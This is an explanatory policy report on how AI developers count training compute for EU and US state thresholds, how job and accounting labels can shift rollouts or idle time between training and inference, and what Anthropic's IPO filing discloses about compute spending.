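# Booking AI training compute as research, evaluation or inference: how the labels work and what evidence exposes them

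## How a compute figure is produced and where labels enter it

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, counted under a stated rule. The unit is the FLOP (floating-point operation), a single addition or multiplication. Totals run to more than 25 digits, so people write them in shorthand, where 1e26 means a 1 followed by 26 zeros.

Regulators adopted the figure because it loosely tracks what a model can do and because a developer can estimate it before release. Under the European Union's AI Act, a general-purpose model trained with more than 1e25 FLOP is presumed to be high-impact, and its developer must notify the European Commission, evaluate the model and report serious incidents. A developer that wants to avoid those duties has a motive to report a lower number. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Commission's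 Joint Research Centre, lists under-reporting as one of two main ways of failing to comply, the other being to leave a model undeclared.

Over a year, a developer uses its chips to train models, test them, run unsuccessful experiments and answer users' questions. No instrument displays the total for training, so someone has to sort this work before adding up the part that counts. Much of the sorting relies on labels that people attached to individual jobs for other reasons, such as getting a place in a queue or charging the right budget.

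### The machines and the work they do

An accelerator is a chip that performs many multiplications at once. Most are graphics processing units, or GPUs, and Nvidia's H100 is a common model. A cluster is a set of servers full of these chips, connected by a network fast enough for thousands of them to work on one model together. The two clusters that Shanghai AI Laboratory devoted to language models in 2023 had a total of 4,704 GPUs, according to *Characterization of Large Language Model Development in the Datacenter* (2024). In 2024, the Memphis cluster of the AI company xAI reached 100,000.

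An accelerator-hour is one chip reserved for one hour, whether busy or idle. Utilisation is the share of a chip's peak arithmetic speed that a job achieves. It never comes near 100%, because chips wait for data from memory and for earlier steps to finish. Erben and colleagues give 20% to 60% as the usual range for training language models.

In pre-training, a model learns to predict the next piece of text across a very large dataset. Fine-tuning continues the training on a smaller, chosen dataset to shape how the model behaves. In reinforcement learning, the model generates outputs, called rollouts, and a scoring process rates them. Training then adjusts the model's weights (the numbers it has learned) to make high-scoring outputs more likely. Evaluation runs the model on tests without changing its weights.

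"Inference" is an ambiguous label because in company budgets it usually means serving users, while in engineering it means any running of a model to produce output. The engineering sense includes generating rollouts, since the chip does much the same work whether the text goes to a customer or a training program.

A simple division into training and inference also leaves out some uses of compute. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, point to small-scale experiments, the generation of artificial training data and models that are never released. Research and development compute includes all of these and the final training run, meaning the pre-training and post-training (fine-tuning and reinforcement learning) that produced a released model's weights.

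### From a job to a line in a report

An engineer who wants to fine-tune a model on 512 chips overnight writes a short script and submits it to a scheduler, the program that assigns jobs to machines. One such scheduler is Slurm, which Shanghai AI Laboratory ran on one of its two clusters. The manual page for Slurm's submission command, SchedMD's *sbatch*, describes an option for naming the account to which the job is charged. The account name is "an arbitrary string", and a user can change it after submission. Another field takes a free-text comment, and neither entry depends on what the script does.

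A site can attach conditions to the use of its accounts. The University of Bern's *Submitting Jobs*, a guide for users of the university's cluster, requires a valid project identifier for the pay-as-you-go account, a particular service class for the investor account and a reservation for the teaching account. Such conditions establish that a user may charge jobs to an account, but they are weak evidence of what kind of computation those jobs perform.

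The engineer could honestly choose more than one label. If the model is for a single product, she may charge the job to that product's budget. If she is testing whether a new mixture of data helps, the job is research. But if the result is so good that a colleague builds the next release on it, the research label, which was correct when she submitted the job, becomes false and stays that way unless someone changes it.

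The scheduler keeps a record of each job, which in Shanghai included the submission, start and end times, the final status, the chips and memory requested, and the working directory, among other details. These records are good evidence of a job's size and duration, but its purpose is harder to recover. The published breakdown of the Shanghai workload has a category called "Other" for jobs that remained unclassified.

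A platform team usually decides which queues exist and who may use them, aiming for speed and fair access. The Shanghai operators reserved most of their chips for pre-training and ran evaluation at low priority on the rest, so evaluation jobs waited longest even though they were short and small. Under such an arrangement, an engineer in a hurry might submit an evaluation to a training queue, which would raise the training total. The laboratory also served its users from a separate cluster. Where a developer does this, the cluster's name partly determines how a job is labelled, and any rollouts that run on the serving machines are initially recorded as inference.

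Next, the finance department multiplies hours by a rate and charges the result to cost centres, the internal accounts to which a company assigns spending, usually by team or purpose. This outline follows ordinary cost accounting, because AI companies rarely disclose how they allocate compute. The cost centre determines whose budget is charged. If a research team borrows the serving team's machines to generate rollouts, finance can reasonably charge either team. It can also move the charge at the end of the quarter, in which case the accounts will not match the scheduler log for the same hours.

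In the last step, the compliance team receives totals by account or cost centre, decides which headings correspond to training under the applicable rule, and adds up those totals. The team may never see a job script. Erben and colleagues suggest that companies' internal estimates may be less documented and traceable than regulation would require, and note that there is no standard method for measuring training compute across different kinds of model and training.

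Even a careful compliance team will have trouble counting training compute, because engineers' categories differ from legal ones. *Characterization of Large Language Model Development in the Datacenter* divides the work into five stages: data preparation, pre-training, alignment, evaluation and deployment. Alignment includes both fine-tuning, which changes the weights, and prompt engineering, which changes only the wording of the input. Distillation, in which a smaller model learns from a larger one, appears under deployment as a way to make serving cheaper. Even if every job were labelled correctly, a compliance officer who added up pre-training and alignment would count prompt engineering as training and miss distillation.

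The effect of a wrong label depends heavily on how much chip time the job used. On Kalos, the larger of the Shanghai clusters, pre-training made up 3.2% of jobs and 94.0% of chip time, while evaluation made up 92.9% of jobs and 0.8% of chip time. *SAKURAONE* (2026), a study of a cluster with a single language-model developer as its tenant, found a similar skew, with jobs on 17 or more servers making up 3.3% of the count and 73.3% of the chip time. The Shanghai records date from 2023, and a company that now spends heavily on reinforcement learning would probably show different proportions. Still, in clusters like these a developer could mislabel thousands of small tests with little effect on the total, which depends mostly on how a few very large jobs are labelled.

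### The hardware formula

To turn hours into FLOP, a developer needs an estimate of how fast the chips worked. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) give this formula for the hardware-based approach:

C = N × L × H × U

Here C is training compute in FLOP, N the number of chips, L the duration in seconds, H the peak speed of one chip in FLOP per second, and U the average utilisation. If the number of chips changes during training, the developer calculates each period separately and adds the results. N × L is the total in chip-seconds, so a figure in accelerator-hours can replace it if multiplied by 3,600.

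The guidelines include a worked example for an image-generation model. The developer's documentation gives 200,000 GPU-hours, while the peak of 3e14 FLOP per second and the utilisation of 50% are assumed. The result is 200,000 × 3,600 × 3e14 × 0.5, or about 1e23 FLOP.

Each input can be wrong without any intent to mislead. Peak speed depends on the number format. An H100 reaches close to 1e15 FLOP per second with 16-bit numbers and about twice that with 8-bit ones. Confusion over utilisation can cause a larger error, because monitoring software commonly reports a "GPU utilisation" figure that measures the share of time a chip is doing anything at all. The median of that figure was 97% on one Shanghai cluster and 99% on the other. An analyst who used 0.99 in the formula when the correct value was 0.40 would overstate training compute by a factor of about 2.5.

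A count of chip-hours that includes only jobs with the status "completed" may miss most of the training, because a long training run can crash or be cancelled and then resume from a saved copy of the weights. In Shanghai, jobs that ran to completion used only 20% to 30% of GPU resources, and on the *SAKURAONE* cluster, jobs that users cancelled dominated chip time.

A second method multiplies the number of a model's parameters (its weights) by the number of text fragments in the training data, then by six. Erben and colleagues compared the two methods on 23 models and found that the estimates differed by a factor of about 1.4 on average, so the second method is a useful but loose check on the first.

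The hardware formula has no term for purpose, so it counts a chip-second of rollouts the same way as a chip-second of customer service. The classifying happens earlier, when someone selects the hours that go into N × L. Erben and colleagues see an advantage in leaving purpose out, because the formula then captures the compute used by any training technique, including ones nobody has thought of yet. They also see a drawback, which is that nobody can work out from a hardware total alone how many FLOP each technique used.

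### An invented fleet

This example uses an invented developer to show how much that selection can change the compute figure, because no well-documented public case of an AI developer deliberately relabelling training compute is available. The developer runs 100,000 accelerators, each with a peak speed of 1e15 FLOP per second, for one year of 8,760 hours, which makes 876 million accelerator-hours. At $2 per accelerator-hour, within the range of $1.50 to $3.00 that Denain and Wu assume, the year costs about $1.75 billion.

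The developer books 62.5 million of those hours as training, the equivalent of 25,000 chips working for about 104 days. Utilisation was 40%, so the compliance team calculates:

62.5 million × 3,600 × 1e15 × 0.40 = 9e25 FLOP

Suppose the applicable rule imposes duties above 1e26 FLOP. Erben and colleagues recommend raising the EU's threshold to this level from the current 1e25. The developer reports 9e25 FLOP, so the duties would not apply.

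Another 350 million hours carry the label of inference. Most of them did serve users, but 83.3 million went to rollouts for the model's reinforcement learning, which the rule in this example counts as training. Generating text one piece at a time uses a chip's arithmetic poorly, so these hours ran at 10% utilisation:

83.3 million × 3,600 × 1e15 × 0.10 = 3e25 FLOP

The true total is 1.2e26 FLOP, which is over the line.

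| Label in the developer's books | Accelerator-hours (millions) | Cost (millions of dollars) | Utilisation | FLOP that the rule counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 62.5 | 125 | 40% | 9e25 |
| Inference: serving users | 266.7 | 533 | not needed | none |
| Inference: rollouts | 83.3 | 167 | 10% | 3e25 |
| Research, evaluation and idle time | 463.5 | 927 | not needed | none |
| Whole fleet | 876 | 1,752 | | 1.2e26 |

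Both utilisation figures are plausible but uncertain. The 40% is in the middle of the usual range for language-model training. Denain and Wu assume a lower 15% to 35% for pre-training, partly because they were modelling H800 chips, which have slower memory and connections than the H100. The 10% for reinforcement learning falls within both ranges they give, 5% to 20% in their main text and 1% to 10% in their appendix.

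The rollouts look larger in hours and dollars than in FLOP. They cost the developer a third more than everything it booked as training, but add only a third as many operations. An outsider looking at spending would see a large amount booked in the wrong category. The shift is smaller in FLOP, the unit the rule uses, but it matters because the reported figure was already close to the threshold.

The 463.5 million hours of research, evaluation and idle time are by far the largest block outside the training total, and in this example they are properly excluded. A permitted exclusion is compute that the applicable rule allows a developer to leave out. For example, the European Commission lets developers omit evaluations that serve only to diagnose a model. Leaving out such compute, however much there is, conceals nothing from a regulator who knows the rule.

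Reclassification means taking compute that the applicable rule counts as training and booking it under a label that the rule leaves out. Doing this with the rollouts lowers the reported figure by a quarter of the true total.

An honest error in estimating utilisation can also put the reported figure below the threshold, even when every label is correct. If utilisation was really 45%, five points above the compliance team's estimate, the 62.5 million training hours come to 1.01e26 FLOP, which crosses the threshold even without counting the rollouts. The European Commission allows for such imprecision. An estimate must be accurate, in the developer's best judgement, to within 30% of the reported figure, and the developer should document its assumptions. For a reported figure of 9e25, that margin extends up to 1.17e26. The invented developer's true total is just above this, so with slightly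 fewer rollouts the whole omission would have fitted within a tolerance meant for uncertain measurements.

Mislabelling can be an honest error. The script that launched the rollouts may have come from a template whose default account belonged to the serving team, and nobody noticed. Or a manager who knew the rule may have told the engineers to leave that default alone. The scheduler log would contain the same 83.3 million hours under the same account in both cases. The difference is what the people who set or kept the label knew, and evidence of that would have to come from messages and instructions, or from what the developer did once someone pointed out the mistake.

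## What the rules count as training compute

Whether the invented developer booked its rollouts wrongly depends on which rule applies. The inference label is accurate if the rule counts only the operations that adjust a model's weights. If the rule also counts generating training data, the label wrongly leaves 83.3 million accelerator-hours out of the training total.

The European Commission has issued detailed guidance on what developers should count as training compute, while laws in California, New York and Illinois give only a short definition. Outside experts and an industry body have also proposed methods, which have no legal force but cover some cases that the laws leave open.

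### The European Commission's general rule

The AI Act's threshold of 1e25 FLOP applies to the "cumulative" compute used in training. According to the Act's preamble, this covers compute used in activities meant to make a model more capable before deployment, such as pre-training, synthetic data generation (using a model to produce training material) and fine-tuning.

An annex to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), which also contain the hardware formula, explains which compute to count. The Commission chose not to give a complete list because training methods vary so much and change so fast. As a general rule, developers should count all compute that contributed, or will contribute, to the model's capabilities. This always includes compute that directly contributes to updating the model's parameters.

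The rule covers more than the updates themselves. When a developer trains on synthetic data that the public cannot access, it must count the compute used to generate that data, including the compute for any samples it discarded. In the Commission's example, a developer that generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10 counts the compute for all 100, because it needed the full set to find those 10.

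The annex does not name reinforcement learning rollouts, but they appear to fall under both the general rule and the provision on synthetic data, because a developer generates them privately to train on and they make the model more capable. Neither fact depends on whose machines produced the rollouts or which account was charged.

A developer that averages the weights of several models, or starts from the weights of an existing one, also counts the compute that produced those weights. If it trained a model with 8e24 FLOP and later trained the same model with another 4e24 FLOP, the total would be 1.2e25 FLOP, and it could not treat the second stage as a separate small project that stays under the threshold.

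The Commission uses "training compute" for two different quantities. It uses the cumulative total to decide whether a model poses systemic risk, the Act's term for large-scale dangers specific to the most advanced models. For models below that level, the phrase covers only compute that directly contributes to parameter updates. This smaller quantity is relevant to the Commission's test for whether a model is general-purpose, which uses a figure of 1e23 FLOP. A developer that compared the smaller quantity with the 1e25 threshold would leave out the compute used to generate synthetic data, even if it labelled every job correctly.

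### What the Commission lets developers leave out

The annex also lists examples of compute that developers need not include, and the Commission warns that the list may change as technology evolves.

The exclusion for purely diagnostic evaluations also covers red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke harmful behaviour. It applies to a test that helps managers decide whether to release a model, but not to one whose graded answers go back into the training data, even if the job's name still contains "eval".

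Probably the largest exclusion, by compute, is research that helps a model only through what people learn from it. A month of experiments that leads to a more efficient training technique adds nothing to the total. Failed experiments in generating synthetic data are also excluded, as long as the developer discards the results.

This last provision overlaps awkwardly with the rule on discarded samples. Suppose a developer generates ten batches of data, trains on one and deletes nine. The nine could be failed experiments, which it may omit, or the rejected part of a selection process, which it must count. The Commission's reasoning suggests that the answer depends on whether the developer had to generate the nine to obtain the tenth. Nine failed attempts using different methods look like research, while nine batches from one method that scored slightly below the tenth look like selection. An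 engineer could probably tell the difference, but the annex contains no test that would stop a developer from calling every rejected batch an experiment.

Developers can also omit the compute used to train certain supporting models. These include the larger, or parent, model in distillation, reward models that score outputs during reinforcement learning, and value functions that predict how well an unfinished attempt will turn out.

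The exclusion covers the compute used to train these models, and the annex does not directly address the compute used to run them. The general rule appears to include the compute used for a reward model's scoring, since the scores steer the updates to the main model's weights. For parent models, the exclusion can be very large. If a developer used 5e25 FLOP to train a parent and 8e24 to train the smaller model it releases, the smaller model's total would include the 8e24 and the compute used to generate private training data with the parent, but none of the 5e25.

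Publicly accessible synthetic data is exempt because developers may be unable to distinguish it from other public material. That reason makes sense for text collected from the web, but less so for data that a developer generates and then publishes, which the wording also seems to exempt. Publishing the data would also give it to competitors, which should limit the appeal of doing this.

The remaining item is recomputation, which saves memory by calculating intermediate results again instead of storing them. It adds operations without improving the model.

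The guidelines do not bind developers, because only the Court of Justice of the European Union can give an authoritative interpretation of the Act. But the European Commission intends to base its enforcement on them, and according to the guidelines, its power to impose fines begins on 2 August 2026. A compute figure that departs from the guidelines is therefore a good sign that the Commission would object, though not proof of a breach. The Commission may amend or withdraw the guidelines, so the version also matters. The Commission's website dates them 18 July 2025, and as of May 2026 the page listed no amendment.

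### One definition in three American states

California's SB 53, archived in AGORA as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), applies to "frontier models", which are broadly trained, general-purpose models that took more than 1e26 integer or floating-point operations to train. The total must include the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification the developer makes to an existing model.

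New York's RAISE Act, as amended by the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), has the same counting rule. The amended law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the legal alert *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Illinois's SB 315, the General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, contained the rule when it passed its first chamber. *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, the law firm Morrison Foerster's summary of the enacted law, describes the same threshold and a total that includes the original run and material modifications. Another firm's summary, Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), treats the three laws as a common regulatory model.

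The definition explicitly includes reinforcement learning, so a developer cannot leave it out merely because it came after pre-training. But the lawmakers did not specify which operations reinforcement learning consists of. The natural reading includes generating rollouts, since a model must produce outputs before it can learn from their scores. A developer that wanted a lower figure might argue that only the weight updates are training and the rest is inference. This reading is strained, but the definition does not expressly exclude it.

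The definition also does not mention synthetic data, discarded samples, reward models or evaluations. It refers to "the original training run" in the singular, which suggests, without stating, that abandoned runs do not count. It gives no estimation method or error margin.

According to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), the first version of New York's law covered models that took more than 1e26 operations and cost more than $100 million in compute, as well as any model distilled from a frontier model. The amendment removed both the cost requirement and the distillation clause. The distillation clause made the first version broader in one respect, because a developer could not have escaped the law by training a large parent and releasing a small model that learned from it. The cost requirement would have made a company's spending records directly relevant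 to whether the law applied, and moving rollouts to another cost centre might have lowered both the dollar figure and the operation count.

Developers in these states do not publish their compute totals in the transparency reports that the three laws require. The reports cover matters such as a model's release date, languages and intended uses, and those from large developers also include summaries of risk assessments. The compute total is used only to determine whether the law applies. A wrong label could lead to a wrong number in a notification under the EU rules, but in California it might lead to no report at all, which an outsider would find harder to question.

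In California and New York, the definition of a frontier developer includes a company that has begun training and intends to use enough compute to cross the threshold, so a planning document that budgets for 1.2e26 operations would be relevant before the run ends. California's Department of Technology must review the definitions every year, starting by January 2027, and consider whether outsiders could verify that a model is covered.

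### A test with two questions

Erben and colleagues, whose study for the Joint Research Centre does not represent the Commission's position, propose a way to classify techniques that no list anticipates. They start from the assumption that compute counts if it directly contributes to parameter updates in the released model. For doubtful cases, a developer asks two questions:

1. Does the computation directly update the final model's parameters?
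2. Does it create inputs that are specific to the model and depend on the model's current state?

The compute counts if the answer to either question is yes. The second question matters most for work that a developer might record as inference. It covers data that a model generates about its own performance as it improves, including the games that the Go-playing program AlphaGo Zero played against itself. Material that any developer could use to train any model does not count.

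The test can divide a single procedure into small parts. In 2024 the research institute AllenAI published its method for fine-tuning Tülu 405B, a language model, to give answers that people prefer. The developers sent prompts to their own model and to several outside models. Another model graded the answers, and the developers paired good answers with bad ones. Their own model then calculated its probability of writing each answer, and the training compared those probabilities with those from the model being trained.

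Erben and colleagues exclude the compute used to produce the prompts, answers and grades, because other developers could reuse them. They count the compute used to calculate the probabilities, which are useful only for training that model. Calculating the probabilities and training the model together took only about 5e20 FLOP, compared with 4e25 for the original model.

The distinction is harder to apply to rollouts. AlphaGo Zero's games count, but the answers excluded in the Tülu example include some that the developers' own model also generated for its own training. The difference is that AlphaGo Zero kept producing new games as its abilities changed, and those games would have been much less useful for training another model. Reinforcement learning rollouts resemble the games if a language model generates new ones at each stage. A stored set of answers, generated once and usable for several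 models, is closer to the Tülu case. A developer might therefore have an honest argument for excluding some of what it calls rollouts under this test, though probably not under the Commission's, which counts private synthetic data even if others could reuse it.

The study also proposes that a developer need not track techniques in detail if it certifies that together they use less than 20% of total training compute. If the authority had concerns about risk, it could still ask the developer to count a particular technique.

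The 20% comes from the gap, a factor of about 1.4, between the hardware method and the parameter method. Erben and colleagues recommend reporting both figures and using their geometric mean, the square root of the two multiplied together. If one estimate is *a* and the other 1.4*a*, the mean is:

√(a × 1.4a) ≈ 1.18a

The result is about 18% above the lower estimate, which they round up to 20%. They argue that techniques with a smaller effect fall within the uncertainty of the measurement. They add that compute thresholds work on a scale of tenfold differences, so mistaking a 2e25 FLOP run for a 4e25 FLOP run would matter little.

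That argument is persuasive for a regulator trying to tell large models from small ones, but less so for a developer just below a threshold, where a small omission determines whether any duties apply. Measurement error can also raise or lower the total, while knowingly leaving out a technique always lowers it.

### How broad the count should be

The Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief* on measuring training compute argues for a count that companies can carry out consistently. The Forum, an industry consortium, regards compute as a temporary stand-in for better measures of capability and wants the effort of counting to be proportionate to its purpose. It would exclude recomputation and discarded versions or branches of a model, because information from those branches is not explicitly included in the final model. It would also accept approximations that together change the total by less than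 5%. If several variants of one model exceed a threshold, a developer would report only the best of them in a fixed period, such as six months.

The strongest argument for leaving out discarded work is that nobody knows how to divide its compute among models. An experiment in January may improve every model a company trains for the next three years, and other companies' models too if the company publishes the result. Assigning all the compute to the first model would be arbitrary, and adding it to every model's total would count it many times. Erben and colleagues agree with the Forum on this point, comparing discarded branches to insights from earlier research, which no one adds to a new model's total.

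Supporting models raise similar difficulties. Erben and colleagues argue that even an analyst with full access to a company's records could not work out how much of a reward model's training compute had contributed to the main model's capability. Some of the compute may also have run on hardware that the developer cannot inspect, for example when it buys outputs from another company's model. A rule that required precise figures for all of this would lead to a lot of guesswork.

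Critics of narrow counting worry that the compute figure will stop reflecting capability. *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies*, by the research organisation Epoch AI, puts pre-training at 90% to 99% of total training compute when the EU drafted the AI Act. Developers now rely heavily on distillation, synthetic data, reward models and post-training for reasoning, which can use large amounts of compute and often go uncounted. If a company shifts compute from pre-training to these methods, its models may become more capable while the official total stays flat or falls.

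Every exclusion also gives developers a reason to relabel or redesign work so that it falls into the excluded category. Erben and colleagues warn that each regulatory definition encourages designs that technically comply but defeat the purpose of the count. They therefore advise against exempting training done for safety, since safety and capability are hard to separate and the exemption would weaken the definition.

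The proposal from Erben and colleagues has a gap of this kind. They consider a developer that trains ten models with 1e25 FLOP each and combines them into one larger model. The total would be 1e26 FLOP under the Commission's rule on combined weights, but 1e25 under their proposal, which counts only the largest component. They acknowledge that a developer could hide compute this way, but they see no evidence that the method would become common or be an efficient way to train, and they would revisit the rule if such evidence appeared. This seems reasonable for an advisory study, but a regulator might be less willing to wait, since a developer using the method would have little reason to disclose it.

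Supporters of a narrow count can reply that a broad one has drawbacks too. Erben and colleagues point out that adding up the compute of merged models could discourage a useful technique, because the merged model's capabilities do not grow in proportion to the total. More detailed tracking also costs money, and if companies cannot follow a rule consistently, nobody will be able to compare their figures.

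The Forum, the Commission and Erben and colleagues would all leave out ordinary failed experiments. They differ more over generated data and supporting models, which the Forum's brief does not address. The Commission counts private synthetic data in full but excludes the training of reward models and parent models.

The Commission's position has a practical advantage in cases of relabelling. For most workloads, whether the compute counts as training depends more on whether the output went into the model than on what the engineer intended when she submitted the job. A developer can document where the output went with a lineage record, the chain of checkpoints and datasets that shows which jobs fed a released model. The position is weaker on the exclusion for failed data experiments, because the records may show that the developer deleted the data but not why it generated them.

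### Common workloads under each rule

This table applies the rules to work that developers often label as something other than training. An ablation is an experiment that removes or changes one part of training to measure its effect. "Probably" marks an inference from general wording, and "unclear" means the text supports more than one answer.

| Workload | European Commission | State laws | Erben and colleagues | Frontier Model Forum |
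|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning rollouts | Probably counted | Probably counted | Counted if they depend on the model's current state | Unclear |
| Discarded synthetic data | Counted if private and part of a selection; excluded if from a failed experiment | Unclear | Excluded if other models could use it | Unclear |
| Failed runs whose weights nobody reuses | Excluded | Probably excluded | Excluded | Excluded |
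| Ablations | Excluded | Probably excluded | Excluded | Excluded |
| Evaluations | Excluded if purely diagnostic | Probably excluded | Excluded unless they shape the training data | Probably excluded |
| Training a reward model | Excluded | Unclear | Excluded if it stays fixed while the main model trains | Unclear |
| Running a reward model during training | Probably counted | Probably counted | Counted | Unclear |
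| Serving users | Probably excluded | Probably excluded | Excluded | Probably excluded |

The compute used in a failed run may need to be split. If a run crashes and resumes from a saved copy of the weights, the compute up to that copy counts because it contributed to the final model. None of the texts directly addresses the compute used between the last saved copy and the crash, which produced updates that the developer lost and had to repeat.

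Serving compute is also hard to classify when a developer answers customers' questions and later trains a model on the answers. The serving label was accurate at the time. But the answers have since become private synthetic data, and the Commission's wording makes no exception for data that first had another use. Read literally, it would require the developer to go back and count the compute that produced the answers.

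### The tolerances applied to the fleet

The invented developer reported 9e25 FLOP and omitted 3e25 of rollouts, so the true total is 1.2e26. In the EU, the omission would not change its duties, because even the reported figure is nine times the 1e25 threshold. The three states' laws give the least guidance on what to count, but their 1e26 threshold lies between the reported and true totals, so the model is a frontier model only if the rollouts count.

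The omitted 3e25 FLOP is just over the Commission's 30% margin, which is 2.7e25 FLOP for a reported 9e25. It would fall within the margin if the 30% were calculated from the true total, because it is only 25% of that total. It would also fall within the existing margin if the rollouts had run at 9% utilisation instead of 10%, because they would then have used exactly 2.7e25 FLOP.

A developer that knew about the rollouts could not rely on the margin in any case. Its estimate must still be its best judgement, and the Commission offers the margin because precise figures are hard to obtain, particularly before training ends. That difficulty applies to a developer that is unsure whether its chips ran at 9% or 10%, but not to one that knows its total excludes 83.3 million hours of relevant work, even if the missing amount is less than 30%.

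The 20% allowance proposed by Erben and colleagues works differently, because it does permit a developer to leave minor techniques out of its detailed tracking. The base is total training compute, so the largest omission *x* that could accompany a reported 9e25 satisfies:

x / (9e25 + x) = 0.20

This gives 2.25e25 FLOP for the rollouts and a total of 1.125e26. The rollouts are 20% of the total, which is too much for the allowance. At 7% utilisation they would come to 2.1e25, or about 19% of the total, and the developer could have left them out of its detailed tracking even though the true total of 1.11e26 was above the states' threshold. Under the Forum's 5% tolerance, the developer could omit only about 4.7e24.

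Discarded rollouts could matter more than any of these tolerances. Suppose the developer trained on only a tenth of what it generated and counted only that tenth's compute. It would add 3e24 FLOP instead of 3e25 and report 9.3e25, still under the states' threshold. Under the Commission's example of the 100 samples, the developer would have to count the rest. The state laws contain no equivalent instruction, so it could present the lower figure as based on a good-faith reading of them.

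## How company accounts divide compute spending

The hypothetical developer's accountants sort the same 876 million accelerator-hours as its compliance team, but to calculate profit. Investors want to know how much it costs to serve a paying customer and how much the company is spending on products it does not yet sell. Ordinary accounts have no line for training compute, so a company's books can be accurate without showing how much of the compute bill paid for training.

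### From an invoice to three lines

A US software company usually groups its operating costs by purpose, and compute can fall into three of the categories. Cost of revenue is what the company spends to deliver what customers paid for, which for an AI developer mostly means running models for them. Research and development covers creating new products and improving existing ones. Sales and marketing covers winning customers, and it includes compute if the company treats free access to a model as a way to attract subscribers.

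Finance begins with the costs it can charge directly. Cloud customers can tag the machines they rent with short labels, such as a team or product name, and then group the monthly bill by tag. On a company's own cluster, finance can use the account name in the scheduler to choose the cost centre.

Each cost centre in turn belongs to one of the three lines. The post-training team's cost centre would normally go under research and development, and the serving team's under cost of revenue. Moving a cost centre to another line has a larger effect than changing any single tag, because it moves everything the team spent.

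Some compute costs don't clearly belong to any one team. Chips stand idle between jobs, every team uses the network, and some jobs have no tag. Finance pools these costs and divides them using a formula called an allocation key. The key might be the hours each team used or the number of chips each team asked to reserve. Hours used are easy to measure, but reserved chips may better reflect why the company bought the spare capacity. US accounting rules call for a "reasonable" allocation of indirect costs to research and development, but the company chooses the key.

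### One bill under three formulas

The invented fleet costs $1,752 million a year. Its books group research, evaluation and idle time together as 463.5 million hours. Suppose 113.5 million of those hours were idle. Finance charges training, research and evaluation, a total of 412.5 million hours and $825 million, directly to research and development. It charges the 350 million hours labelled inference, including the rollouts, to cost of revenue, for a total of $700 million. That leaves $227 million of idle time to divide.

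Suppose also that customers paid the developer $2 billion that year. Gross margin is the share of revenue left after cost of revenue, and investors use it to judge whether a company makes money on each sale.

| How finance assigns the idle time | Research and development ($ millions) | Cost of revenue ($ millions) | Gross margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| In proportion to hours used | 948 | 804 | 60% |
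| All to serving, which needs spare chips for busy periods | 825 | 927 | 54% |
| All to research, which uses whatever customers leave free | 1,052 | 700 | 65% |

A finance director could defend any of these methods. Changing from the second to the third reclassifies $227 million of compute spending and raises gross margin by 11 percentage points, although the chips did the same work and the bill is the same.

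Allocated idle time can also distort a compute estimate. Under the first method, the 62.5 million training hours attract a proportional share of the idle hours, about 9.3 million. If the compliance team took its hours from finance's report without knowing this, it would calculate:

71.8 million × 3,600 × 1e15 × 0.40 = 1.03e26 FLOP

Counting idle chips would make the developer appear to have crossed the 1e26 threshold even before anyone counted the rollouts. The compliance team could avoid this error by taking its hours from the scheduler, or by keeping the longer total and lowering utilisation to about 35% to match.

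### What Anthropic has disclosed

On 26 October 2026, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a prospectus for selling shares to the public. The prospectus is preliminary, and Anthropic warns on the cover that the information is incomplete and may change. A week later, the company added third-quarter results in *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). Strauss and O'Reilly (2026) point out in *Anthropic Needs to Disclose Its Tokenomics Before Its IPO* that auditors have checked the annual accounts but not the 2026 results.

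Anthropic reports a total for compute and infrastructure as well as the usual expense lines by purpose. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) combines the two and adds its own estimates, which the table marks separately.

| | First half of 2025 ($ billions) | First half of 2026 ($ billions) | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 1.16 | 16.29 | Disclosed |
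| Compute and infrastructure, all uses | 2.33 | 8.95 | Disclosed |
| Cost of revenue | 1.02 | 2.38 | Disclosed |
| Free access to Claude, at most | 0.12 | 0.64 | Estimate by Tom's Hardware |
| Training, research and internal use, at least | 1.20 | 5.93 | Estimate by Tom's Hardware |

Serving paying customers accounted for at most 27% of the compute bill in the first half of 2026. The figure is presumably a maximum because cost of revenue can include expenses other than compute, such as customer support. At least $6.57 billion of the bill went to other uses.

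The $5.93 billion estimate is the closest available figure for spending on model-building, but it is too broad because it includes Anthropic's internal use of Claude, which Tom's Hardware places under research and development. That use is inference in the engineering sense, so the research line contains some inference. The invented developer's accounts have a similar overlap, with some training counted as inference.

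Anthropic describes its compute as "a single, shared resource across all workloads" and, according to Tom's Hardware, does not disclose how it decides the split between training, research and serving. CNN Chile's *Anthropic suma ingresos por US$ 33.242 millones a septiembre* (2026), citing the amended filing, adds that the company assigns capacity to wherever it will be most productive. The same chip might serve customers in the afternoon and train a model overnight, so the company could not account for its compute by giving each chip a permanent label. It would have to measure use over time, and presumably does, since it could not manage the pool otherwise. It has not published any such measurements or said how it treats idle time.

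The share of Anthropic's compute spending that went to serving fell from 44% to 27% in a year, while its margin, the share of revenue left after serving costs, rose from 12% to 85%. Moving costs from serving into research could explain at most roughly nine points of that rise. If serving had stayed at 44% of the larger 2026 compute bill, cost of revenue would have been about $3.9 billion and the margin would still have reached about 76%, because revenue grew so much faster than compute spending. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books* (2026) reports the same pattern for the second quarter alone, when revenue rose 1,368% from a year earlier and compute costs rose 300%. The remaining nine points could come from more efficient serving, a real shift of chips towards research, or a change in the formula for dividing costs, and the published totals are consistent with all three.

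Differences in compute prices complicate the third-quarter figures. CNN Chile reports that compute and infrastructure cost $18.8 billion in the first nine months of 2026, which puts the third quarter alone at about $9.9 billion. About half of that was short-term compute, which *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) puts at $5 billion. Anthropic buys short-term capacity when demand exceeds what it has under contract, and pays more per unit for it.

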